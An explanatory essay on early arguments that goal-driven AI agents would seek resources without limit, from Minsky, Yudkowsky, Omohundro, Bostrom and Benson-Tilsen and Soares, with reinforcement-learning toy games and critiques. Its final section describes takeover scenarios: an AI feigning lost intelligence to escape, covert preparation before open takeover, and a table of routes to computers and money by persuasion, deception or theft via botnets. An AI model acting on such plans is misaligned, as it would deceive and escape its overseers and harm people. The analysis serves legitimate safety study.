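# Early predictions that AI agents would seize computers, money and matter, and what game-playing agents of 2013–2018 did

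## What does it mean for an AI agent to seek resources?

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Resource acquisition means gaining control of something usable for many purposes, such as computing power, money, energy, matter or space. Between 2001 and 2015, several writers predicted that a machine with almost any goal, even a robot built only to play chess, would try to acquire resources, possibly without limit and in secret. From 2013 to 2018, researchers built agents that learned to play games by trial and error.

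Did these agents do what the writers had predicted? If not, were they the kind of machine the predictions were about? We can test whatever answer the game-playing agents suggest on later agents with access to real computers and money.

### Final and instrumental goals

Suppose a woman wants to see her sister in another city. Seeing her sister is a final goal, something she pursues for its own sake. To get there, she needs a train ticket, money to buy it and a free weekend. These are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help her achieve the final one. If her sister came to visit her instead, she would no longer need the ticket.

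Money is useful whether someone wants piano lessons or a new roof. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals make the same instrumental goals useful. Bostrom (2012) named the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* and proposed five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. An agent can have an instrumental goal in his sense without feeling any urge to pursue it. He compares this to filling out a tax return, which helps people with very different aims avoid trouble, though nobody would normally say that humans have a drive to do it.

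The idea is attractive because it might let us predict what an agent will do without knowing its final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this precise by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. Roughly, a goal is convergent if such an agent, reasoning well about means and ends, would be more likely than not to pursue it.

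### Reinforcement learning in one small game

The game-playing agents learned through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them.

Three squares lie in a row, with an apple tree on the left square and a ladder on the right one. The agent starts at the tree. At each step it receives an observation, which is the square it occupies and whether it is carrying the ladder. It then takes one of the three actions in its action space: step left, step right, or pick fruit. It picks up the ladder automatically on reaching it. Picking fruit at the tree earns a reward of 1 without the ladder and 3 with it, and every other action earns 0. Picking fruit at the tree also ends the episode, which is one complete play of the game, and everything returns to its starting place.

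Is the ladder worth fetching? That depends on how much a delayed reward counts. RL usually scores an episode by adding up its rewards after shrinking the later ones:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward after the first action, $R_2$ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Picking the low fruit at once scores 1. Fetching the ladder takes two steps out, two steps back and a pick, so the reward of 3 arrives on the fifth action and scores $3\gamma^4$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that is about 1.97, so the agent does better to fetch the ladder. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the ladder scores only about 0.19, and the agent does better to take the low fruit. The two options score the same when $\gamma$ is about 0.76.

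The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In this game the policy fits in a table with five rows, one for each possible situation. A game that the agent sees as pictures on a screen has far too many situations to list, so a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, replaces the table.

Training starts from roughly random behaviour. In one common method, the learning program keeps an estimate, for each situation, of the discounted reward still to come. After each step, it moves that estimate a small fraction of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the next situation. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate for standing at the tree with the ladder eventually reaches 3. The value is 2.7 one square away with the ladder in hand and 2.43 on the ladder's square, and it falls with each step back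 to 1.97 at the start. The designer attached no reward to the ladder. It acquires value during training because it comes before fruit, which makes it a small example of an instrumental goal. If the agent had never wandered as far as the ladder, the policy would have settled on the low fruit.

### Planning ahead and repeating what worked

A program could also solve the apple game without practice. Given the rules, it could use a model of the game to predict where each possible sequence of actions would lead, score each sequence and carry out the best. A program that searches a model in this way before it acts is called a planner. A trained policy can work without a model or a search, by responding to the current observation in the way that earned reward before.

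The planner and the five-row table behave differently when the game changes. If the ladder is moved to a new square to the left of the tree, a planner with the new map walks left on its first attempt. The table still sends the agent right, to a square that no longer has a ladder and for which the table has no entry. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the resource argument and related arguments, describes a similar real case. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in new surroundings with plenty of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad describes the agent as having developed a goal of collecting keys, but this could equally be called a habit that no longer served its purpose. A planner with the right model and a reward only for chests would have had no use for the spare keys.

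A planner and a trained policy can be hard to tell apart by watching them play. A policy with no model and no search can still set traps several moves deep, because training has favoured moves that later led to wins. Many programs also combine the two designs, with a trained network proposing promising moves and a search checking them. So foresight in play is poor evidence that a system would work out a plan it had never practised. Even a system that does plan can only find plans that its model contains.

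### Inside the game and outside it

The pieces a chess program captures are resources inside the game, because they exist only in the simulated task. The processors it runs on, the electricity that powers them and the bank account used to pay for it are resources outside the game. Gold in a strategy game is also an inside resource, even though it resembles money.

Both kinds of resource could help a chess program win. An extra rook usually does, and extra processors would let the program examine more positions before each move. Designers normally reward the program only for the result, because a reward for captures might produce a program that takes pieces and loses the game. Material on the board is therefore just a means to winning, as a faster computer would be. But the program can't acquire more processors, because its only actions are chess moves.

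*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the underlying contrast with two invented characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head, and she is made of the same stuff, so she can alter herself as she can alter anything else. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and they point out that the leading theories of rational action mostly describe dualistic agents.

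A chess program combines the two cases. Physically, it is in Emmy's position, because it runs on a chip that somebody could upgrade or switch off. But it solves Alexei's kind of problem, taking in a board and returning a move. For such a program to seek processors in any interesting sense, its policy or its model would have to include the fact that it runs on processors, and its action space would have to include some way to get more of them, whether or not the designers intended it.

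### Helping, having a reason and trying

Writers often fail to separate three claims: that resources would help an agent, that the agent has a reason to get them, and that it will try to get them. Bostrom's definition combines these claims in a single sentence. He says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad use the name Goal Realization for the claim that these things would help, and Goal Pursuit for the claim that agents would be likely to pursue them. He argues that moving from the first claim to the second requires a separate argument.

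That resources would help is the easiest claim to defend, and part of it has a short proof. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states it for the case in which a resource simply adds options. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies open to an agent without the resource and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it with the resource, and suppose that everything in $\Pi_1$ is also in $\Pi_2$, at no extra cost and with its value unchanged. Then

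$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ \ge\ \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of following policy $\pi$ and "sup" (supremum) means, in effect, the best value attainable. The best of a longer list cannot be worse than the best of a shorter one. The sign is "at least as great as", so a resource may add nothing: a snow shovel beside the apple tree would leave the best score where it was. The proof also assumes that the resource comes free, and it has no bearing on whether a policy that training has produced makes use of the new options.

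An agent may have no reason to get a resource that would help it, because getting the resource may require giving up too much. It has a reason, on balance, when getting the resource serves its goal better than the alternatives, after counting what it must give up. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the ladder would still help an agent that already had it, but an agent without it has no reason to fetch it. Bostrom allows for this, writing that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily, or to turn raw materials into something useful, may often find the investment not worth making, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power.

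For an agent to try to get a resource, it must in some way register that the resource would help, have an action that leads towards it, and have nothing else in its make-up that outweighs it. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on superintelligent ones. Thorstad emphasises competing goals. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the most alarming predictions need a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, because they concern how far an agent would go: most people seek some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks control of humanity.

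The bank example is less convincing for a machine whose only final goal is to win at chess, because such a machine would have no scruples to weigh against the money. Thorstad mentions but doesn't pursue another difficulty, which seems to me more serious for game-playing programs. Arguments that an agent will pursue something because it is useful often assume that the agent is well described as having goals and choosing whatever best achieves them. A planner fits that description because it is built to choose that way, but a table of habits fits it only in situations where training has made the habits good.

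The prediction has limits even for an ideal chooser. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face, assuming the agent always maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). For example, an agent's choice between a ladder and a spade depends on whether it wants apples or potatoes. He finds the idea more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

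If an agent leaves resources alone, that is direct evidence only against the claim that it would try to get them. The resources might still have helped it, and it might have had a reason to take them that its training never revealed.

### Adult lions and cubs

The reference class of a prediction is the set of cases it applies to, whose behaviour therefore counts for or against it. Suppose a zoologist forecasts that the lions in a certain valley will kill buffalo, and a visitor who watches four cubs there for a month reports that they killed no buffalo. The report is accurate and the cubs are lions, but if the forecast was about adults, the report doesn't count against it.

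Choosing the class is a familiar problem in statistics because every case belongs to many classes. Someone estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash could use the record of all aircraft, of that make, or of that airline over the past ten years, and would get a different figure each time. The natural way to choose the class for a forecast is to check its wording, so if the zoologist wrote only "lions", the visitor has a fair complaint.

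A prediction about a narrow class can't be tested if every counterexample is excluded from the class. If a zoologist predicts that adult lions hunt, then calls every lion that fails to hunt a cub, she has predicted nothing. The prediction needs some mark of adulthood, such as age or weight, that an observer can check without first seeing whether the animal hunts. Cubs still provide some evidence, because they stalk and pounce on one another, and a litter that never did so would be a reason to question the prediction about adults. The game-playing agents raise the same difficulty, since a reader can take the predictions about AI to cover every goal-seeking machine or only highly capable ones that understand the real world and can act in it.

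## Why did early writers expect a machine with a harmless goal to take resources without limit?

The prediction began with a program meant to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. A proof would harm nobody, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that the program might consume the Earth for material to build supercomputers, so that it could search through possible proofs faster. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the remark from a standard AI textbook. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

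### The Riemann hypothesis machine

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) enlarged the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and called it the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. Somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium" (matter arranged for computing), killing everyone in the process.

Yudkowsky identified two design mistakes that could lead to this. In one, the AI wants a proof only because people asked for it, so killing those people defeats its purpose. It might make this blunder by failing to look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, since an AI able to rebuild the solar system should also be able to notice that destroying it isn't friendly. As a crude safeguard, he suggested that the AI could check how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think longer about the big ones. He added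 that if AIs were prone to this sort of blunder, researchers would see plenty of harmless examples in the laboratory first.

Designers might instead make the proof the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one. They have their own reasons for wanting a proof, and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it, but they give the AI the goal without those reasons. Killing people for the proof would then be no mistake by the AI's own standards, so greater intelligence wouldn't correct it. Yudkowsky thought only extremely reckless designers would build such an AI.

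The same work described instrumental convergence eleven years before Bostrom named it. Yudkowsky warned designers to avoid convergent subgoals such as turning all the matter in the solar system into computers or machinery. He conceded that converting everything might bring the AI only a tiny bit closer to its goal. But if the AI's goals attach no value to the solar system as it is now, even a tiny gain is enough reason to convert it.

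He also made an exception for what he called once-off goals, which no later event can undo. An AI that has achieved such a goal has no further reason to exist. In a footnote he guessed that it might then fall idle, keep pursuing some leftover subgoal, or act at random. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like a once-off goal, because nobody can unprove a theorem. However, the exception applies only after the AI has found the proof, so extra computers would still be useful to it during the search.

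Yudkowsky considered convergent subgoals "not a killer problem" because they cannot override a final goal that includes people's welfare. He was explaining why designers had to get the final goal right.

### From chess games to bank robbery

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known example. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he set out to show that a harmless goal doesn't guarantee a harmless system. He presented the paper at a conference of AI researchers in March 2008, in a talk later transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. He said it would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

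How does a robot get from chess to crime? Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, covers the distance in three sentences. With the steps that he leaves unstated filled in, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The robot judges every possible future by one number, the games of chess that it wins against good players. It prefers more wins to fewer.
2. It needs computing power to choose its moves. It would also benefit from money, which could buy chess books and pay for tutors.
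3. The robot therefore expects to win more games in futures where it has more computing power and money, so getting them becomes an instrumental goal.
4. It considers every way of getting them that it knows about. It could buy processors or earn a fee, but it could also break into other people's computers or rob a bank.
5. The number of games won does not fall when somebody else loses a computer or their savings. The robot therefore has no objection in principle to theft, and it steals whenever it expects theft to produce more wins than the alternatives.

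Omohundro explicitly applies the point in step 5 to murder, which has no negative weight in the chess robot's goal. He also argues that the robot would hurry to acquire resources, because those acquired early are useful for longer and taking them first keeps them from others. Since most resources are in space, he expected such systems to try to explore it.

The weakest step in the argument is from having no objection to theft to robbing a bank. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games over its working life. Stolen money would raise that to 1,050, but if the police catch the robot, they will disconnect it before it plays again. Robbery increases its expected wins only if the chance of capture is below about 4.8%, since 1,050 multiplied by the chance of escape must exceed 1,000. If the robot could earn the same money by giving chess lessons, it would have no reason to risk robbery. Its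 choice therefore depends on how good it is at robbery and what else it could do, as well as on its goal. Omohundro acknowledges something similar about people when he writes that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm. He wanted both cooperative goals and a comparable legal system for machines.

The table of habits that solved the apple game doesn't weigh up possible futures, so why would a chess robot? In the talk, Omohundro answered with a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices are consistent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Inconsistent agents can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards.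 Competitors exploit only the weaknesses they happen to find, but Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to inspect its own design and remove every inconsistency it had the resources to fix.

Bostrom doubts that this pressure is so general. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding some inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of sorting them out. The theorem also doesn't determine what the utility function measures. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot might keep an internal count of its wins. If its goal were to maximize that count, it could increase the number directly and never play another game. His derivation applies only to a robot whose goal concerns games in the world.

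Later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced the resource argument to a conditional: if a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, then it should try to get more. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the system has a reason to get resources, while in his examples of hacking and robbery Omohundro predicts that it will act on that reason. Two qualifications in his other writings help to justify the prediction. Omohundro (2008) applies the arguments to AI systems of any design "as long as they are sufficiently powerful". In the 2013 post, he describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

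### Why the AI would not need to hate anyone

Omohundro's robot harms people because its goal leaves them out. Yudkowsky (2008) made this point in an often-quoted sentence from his chapter in a book on global catastrophes: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..."

In context, the sentence assumes that the AI already has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. A human body is a poor source of raw material for ordinary industry, but machines that can rearrange individual atoms could use a much wider range of materials. Because they also copy themselves, their numbers could grow exponentially, and Yudkowsky imagined an AI using them to rebuild the solar system before anyone could respond.

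The other assumption is that the AI's goal gives no weight to people. Just before the sentence about atoms, Yudkowsky writes that the rebuilding will be fatal if the AI doesn't choose its actions according to how they affect existing patterns, such as living things and people. An AI whose goal did give weight to people would have a reason to leave their atoms where they are. He is therefore describing an AI that is indifferent to people rather than hostile to them.

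In economics, the opportunity cost of using something in one way is the value of its best other use. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky said that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, because the machine could have made paperclips from the person's atoms. Caplan agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice, though he found much of Yudkowsky's vocabulary too technical to judge. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues similarly traced the danger to scarce resources that an AI could use for something else.

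An AI might take matter for two reasons. The Riemann machine uses it to build computers that will help it find a proof. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives examples in which the AI makes its product out of the matter. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, if those happened to satisfy the goal it had learned. Both machines would use the atoms in people's bodies, but the Riemann machine may eventually have a big enough computer, while a machine that makes as many smiley faces as possible can always use more matter.

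In *For FAI*, a discussion on a rationalist forum, a contributor who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living doubts that intelligence alone would make the assumed nanotechnology possible. Moving single atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and the equations that govern atoms become far harder to solve as particles are added. If that is right, the literal claim about atoms is much weaker. A milder form of the claim about indifference still holds, because an AI with ordinary technology could have a use for the land, electricity and water that people depend on.

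### How much is enough?

Indifference explains why an AI might take things that people need, but not why it would keep taking them. One might expect a chess program to have enough computers eventually.

Suppose that a program has an even chance of winning a match, and that each extra machine halves its chance of failing to win. With $k$ extra machines, its chance of winning is

$$P(k) = 1 - 0.5 \times 2^{-k}.$$

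The first extra machine raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second raises it to 0.875. Machine number $k$ adds $2^{-(k+1)}$, half as much as the one before. Suppose each machine also carries a penalty in the same units, so that a penalty of 0.01 cancels out one percentage point of winning chance. The program should keep adding machines as long as the next one adds more than its penalty.

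If the penalty for each machine is 0.01 of a win, the program takes a fifth machine, which raises its chance of winning by about 0.0156, but not a sixth, which would add only 0.0078. It stops at five, with a 98.4% chance of winning. If the penalty is 0.0001, it stops at 12, so a penalty a hundred times smaller adds only seven machines. Even at a trillionth of a win per machine, it would stop at 38.

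If the machines are free and the program values nothing else, it never stops taking them, because each new one still adds something. But if it also places a small value, 0.001, on each machine left with its present owner, it stops at 8, even though the machines are still free.

Omohundro's robot, however, aims to win as many games as possible, and a second machine could play as many games as the first. If one machine is worth its cost, so is the thousandth, so the robot's demand has no limit even at a substantial price. It might run short of good opponents, unless it could make those too. Making as many paperclips as possible and calculating as many digits of pi as possible are goals of the same kind. Whether the demand for resources levels off therefore depends partly on whether the goal is to complete a task or to get as much of something as possible.

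Bostrom went further and argued that, with advanced enough technology, even an agent with a modest goal could want unlimited resources. He gave two reasons why a superintelligence would want more than the computing power needed to run its own mind, even if it had no one to impress. First, advanced technology can turn almost any matter or energy into something useful, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. Second, it makes distant resources extremely easy to obtain. His main example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. Once an agent had developed and launched one successful probe, the copies could spread across much of the observable universe without using any more of the agent's own resources.

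In the chess example, the cost per machine would have fallen to zero. Bostrom can therefore accept that extra resources bring steeply diminishing returns and still conclude that the agent should keep collecting them. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build stronger defences around it and computers to work out better plans for it.

Would impatience stop it? In the apple game, an agent with a low discount factor ignored the ladder because the better fruit came too late. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future in the same way, and he argues that it would have no reason to stop expanding at some later date. Suppose a probe launched $T$ steps from now costs $c$ at launch and returns resources worth $v$ after a further $d$ steps. Its value today is

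$$\gamma^T\left(\gamma^d v - c\right).$$

A launch in the distant future has a value close to zero today because $\gamma^T$ shrinks its cost and its benefit by the same proportion. Whether the launch is worthwhile therefore depends only on the bracket. A very impatient agent may never launch a probe, but an agent that finds the first launch worthwhile will also find a later one worthwhile if the cost, the return and the delay between them stay the same.

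Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it has made exactly 32, or that each one meets the specification, so it checks. Each further check makes it slightly more certain. As long as checking has no downside and the agent has no better use for its time, it will keep testing and acquiring resources to test with. This reopens the case of once-off goals, which Yudkowsky had set aside in 2001. Making 32 paperclips is close to such a goal, but an agent that maximises the probability of success never finishes.

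Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss an obvious remedy, which is to build an agent that stops when it is, say, 99% sure it has achieved its goal, but they are not convinced it would be safe. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1956 that agents should "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. Building a second, powerful agent that does maximise would pass the threshold, and a satisficing agent would have no reason to reject that plan.

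Bostrom's unlimited collector is what he calls a singleton, meaning a superintelligence with no significant rivals. He therefore makes exceptions for agents with costly technology or equal rivals. A late starter, for instance, may find all the accessible resources already taken. A superintelligence that only suspects others exist faces strategic questions that he says nobody fully understands. It might also suspect that another superintelligence is simulating its whole world, which could change what it has reason to do.

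Some goals also rule out seeking resources. Omohundro mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, and says that they don't matter for most real systems. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such goals are easy to write down, so the argument was never that every possible goal leads to expansion. But the example of the machines' owners suggests that even a goal that isn't perverse can limit what an agent takes, if it includes a small additional concern that applies to the things the agent would otherwise take.

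### A proof for an ideal agent

Until 2016 the argument relied on examples and informal reasoning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), then put it into a mathematical model.

They divide the universe into $n$ regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region, and the actions open to it there depend on the resources it has assigned to that region. Actions can consume resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it receives a score,

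$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$ and $U_i$ measures how much the agent likes that state. The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there.

The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually give back the energy used to make them. The first theorem applies to an agent that is indifferent to a region containing a cheap lunch. If the cheap lunch doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan elsewhere, then at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region. Another equally good plan might leave the region alone.

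The second theorem removes that possibility. Let $u$ be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without any help from this one. If the resources here would let it score more than $u$ elsewhere, every optimal plan takes some of them. The third extends the result to an agent that cares about the region, but not enough. If the best and worst states of the region differ in value by $\Delta u$, every optimal plan still takes resources from it whenever

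$$U_{\text{with}} > u + \Delta u,$$

where $U_{\text{with}}$ is the score the agent could reach elsewhere with the region's resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns the bit permanently into X and releases one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. In one example, the world has two regions of three bits each. People live in the first, where every bit is 1. The agent cares only about getting as many 1s as possible in the second, where every bit is 0. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to flip another, and it scores 1. If it burns all three of the people's bits, it can flip all three of its own and score 3.

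Now suppose the agent cares about the people's region almost as much as its own, so that each 1 there is worth 0.9. Leaving the region alone scores 2.7 for the people's bits and 1 for its own, a total of 3.7. Burning one of the people's bits scores 1.8 for theirs and 2 for its own, a total of 3.8, so the agent still takes something. Even if it cared more, it might not leave the region as it found it, because it sets the bits in any region it values to 1, whether or not the inhabitants would have preferred some of them to be 0.

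The theorems follow quickly from the definitions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial. But the theorems show that the conclusion depends on two conditions. The agent must gain more from the extra resources than it loses by taking them, as in the chess example, and it must find the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real program can maximise perfectly and that practical systems rely on shortcuts. Their model describes what such a system would do if it could work out how, but they say it can't be used to predict when the system would start to seek resources.

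Their model is also awkward for computing power, the resource that would be most useful to a chess program. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, like Alexei with his video game, so the model contains none of the agent's processors for it to add to. They suggest a workaround, which they call ad hoc, in which the agent can normally act only once every hundred turns, but more often after it has acquired certain resources. Omohundro welcomed the paper as "a great start" on a science of goal-driven systems.

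### Would it be better to trade?

Some critics accepted that an intelligent machine would look for useful means to its ends, but thought cooperation would be among the most useful. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior" (quoted by Benson-Tilsen and Soares). An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many different starting points. If cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, then by Omohundro's reasoning intelligent machines should come to adopt them. J. Storrs Hall had made a related case in 2007, based on the gains from trade.

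Waser's objection is a good one against the chess robot example. A robot that wants books and tutors for years to come needs booksellers and tutors to keep dealing with it, and they might refuse if it steals. As in the robbery example, a small chance of losing everything can outweigh a moderate gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent does trade, but only while trade brings in more than it could get by force or other means. They think Waser is right as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it gained an overwhelming advantage, it might be able to take far more than anyone would sell it, and nothing in its goal would stop it. The usual economic case for trade shows that even a much more productive party can do better by trading than by working alone, but it doesn't compare trading with taking everything the other party has.

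Bostrom also warns about machines that cooperate only as a means to their goals. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi might behave well as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it calculated that destroying humanity would yield more, it would change its behaviour at once, even though its goal was the same. A record of honest trading would therefore be weak evidence of how such a machine would behave with much more power.

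The physicist Frank Tipler was optimistic for a different reason. He argued that resources are so plentiful in the universe that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful resources elsewhere give a machine no reason to leave the Earth's behind, since it could mine the asteroids and also strip the Earth. To show that it would spare the Earth, one would have to show that stripping the planet would use up more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, because each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, about ten times that much energy in plants and other living matter.

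Their replies to Tipler and Waser both assume a machine that can collect this energy easily and without effective resistance. The disagreement is therefore largely about how powerful the machine would be. A machine that relies on people to run its power stations has good reason to trade with them, even if it has a use for their atoms, but one with the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's scenario could build its own power stations.

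## How was an AI supposed to obtain computers and money without being noticed?

An AI that needs people to run its power stations is vulnerable until it can do without them. Between 2008 and 2014, several writers described how it might collect computers, money and helpers in the meantime. Not all of them assumed that it would have to hide.

### From a mail order to an escape

In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the AI's plan takes about a week. The AI knows how to design molecular machinery but can't physically build it. It emails orders to commercial laboratories, then finds somebody it can pay, blackmail or fool into assembling what arrives. The result is a crude nanosystem, which the AI uses to build better ones. The plan includes no source of money for the orders, and the AI takes no extra computers. It barely needs to hide, because the laboratories and the helper don't have to know what they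 are making and have little time to find out.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, focused more on computers. He noted that raising a child in the United States cost more than 200,000 dollars over 18 years, whereas a digital mind could quickly copy itself onto any suitable machine it had access to. It could buy the machines or take them over with malware (hostile software). It might also earn money, own property or act through a front company. Sotala didn't describe how the mind would hide from its makers, although a front company would conceal who was buying.

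*Our Final Invention* (2013), a popular book by Barrat, opens with a story about how an AI called the Busy Child could escape its makers and hide. Its makers let it collect data from the internet, then cut it off from every network as its intelligence starts to grow rapidly. It improves itself by 3% each time it rewrites its program, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. It wants electricity, and cash "or something else it can exchange for resources". To reach a network, it might promise its makers riches, threaten them or play dead. It might also pretend to have lost its new intelligence, so that somebody connects it to another computer to look for the fault. Once out, it hides copies of itself in cloud computers and hacked machines. Barrat expects it to try every strategy that won't frighten people into unplugging it.

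Bostrom gave the hidden stage a name. Chapter 6 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a takeover scenario in four phases, which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 8*:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes more and more helpful at improving itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI takes over most of this work and rapidly becomes superintelligent.
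3. **Covert preparation.** It works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
4. **Overt implementation.** It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't oppose it.

Bostrom also lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Hacking would let it steal hardware, money and infrastructure; economic productivity would let it earn money; and social manipulation would win it support. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

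In both Bostrom's scenario and Barrat's, the AI becomes superintelligent on its makers' computers and only then seeks more. Yudkowsky's AI is also far cleverer than any human before it sends its first order. Sotala comes closest to describing a weak machine that starts collecting resources early, because he treats extra hardware as one way a digital mind might gain an advantage. He also considered the possibility, as did Yudkowsky and colleagues, that hardware would improve faster than AI software, so that the first capable program would have more computing power available than it needed.

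### Four ways to get a computer

An AI in these accounts can buy what it wants, earn the money to buy it, persuade people to hand it over, or steal it. Whichever it chooses, it must know that computers or money exist and would help it. Its other needs vary:

| Route | Network access | Knowledge of its own hardware | Skill at deceiving people | Reason to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Yes, to place orders and use the new machines | Yes, to know what its program can run on | Little, unless sellers refuse to deal with an AI | Only if its owners would object |
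| Earning | Yes, unless its owners find the customers | No | Little, if the work is honest | Only if its owners would object to what it does with the money |
| Persuasion | No, if somebody reads its output | Yes, if it asks for computers | A great deal, if it has to lie | Strong, if people would refuse once they knew its purpose |
| Theft | Yes, along with skill at breaking into computers or accounts | Yes, if it steals computers | Some, to avoid suspicion | Strong, because the victims would try to stop it |

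The Busy Child starts with persuasion because its makers have disconnected it from the internet. It can't shop, work for strangers or hack, but its makers still read what it writes. Barrat thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly talk its way out, since it would have to persuade its guards only once.

Earning money is the most innocent route, but it has limits. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that making another copy of a working AI is profitable as long as the copy earns more than it costs to run. As the copies compete for jobs, their wages fall until each earns only enough to pay for its hardware. They would then have significant savings only if they pooled their money. Success might also attract attention. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader feared an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered a large part of the world's wealth. Another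 replied that people would permanently shut down the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. An AI trying to go unnoticed would have to keep its gains much smaller.

For theft, Sotala offered a number. Criminals already ran botnets, which are networks of computers that they have secretly taken over, and one estimate put the largest at 350,000 machines. At the time, volunteers were lending 290,000 computers to a scientific project called Folding@home, which together performed about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second. Sotala assumed that future home computers would be a hundred times as powerful, and that a digital mind would need $10^{13}$ operations per second. With these figures, a mind that matched the best criminals could run about

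$$\frac{350{,}000}{290{,}000} \times \frac{100 \times 10^{15}}{10^{13}} \approx 12{,}000$$

copies of itself.

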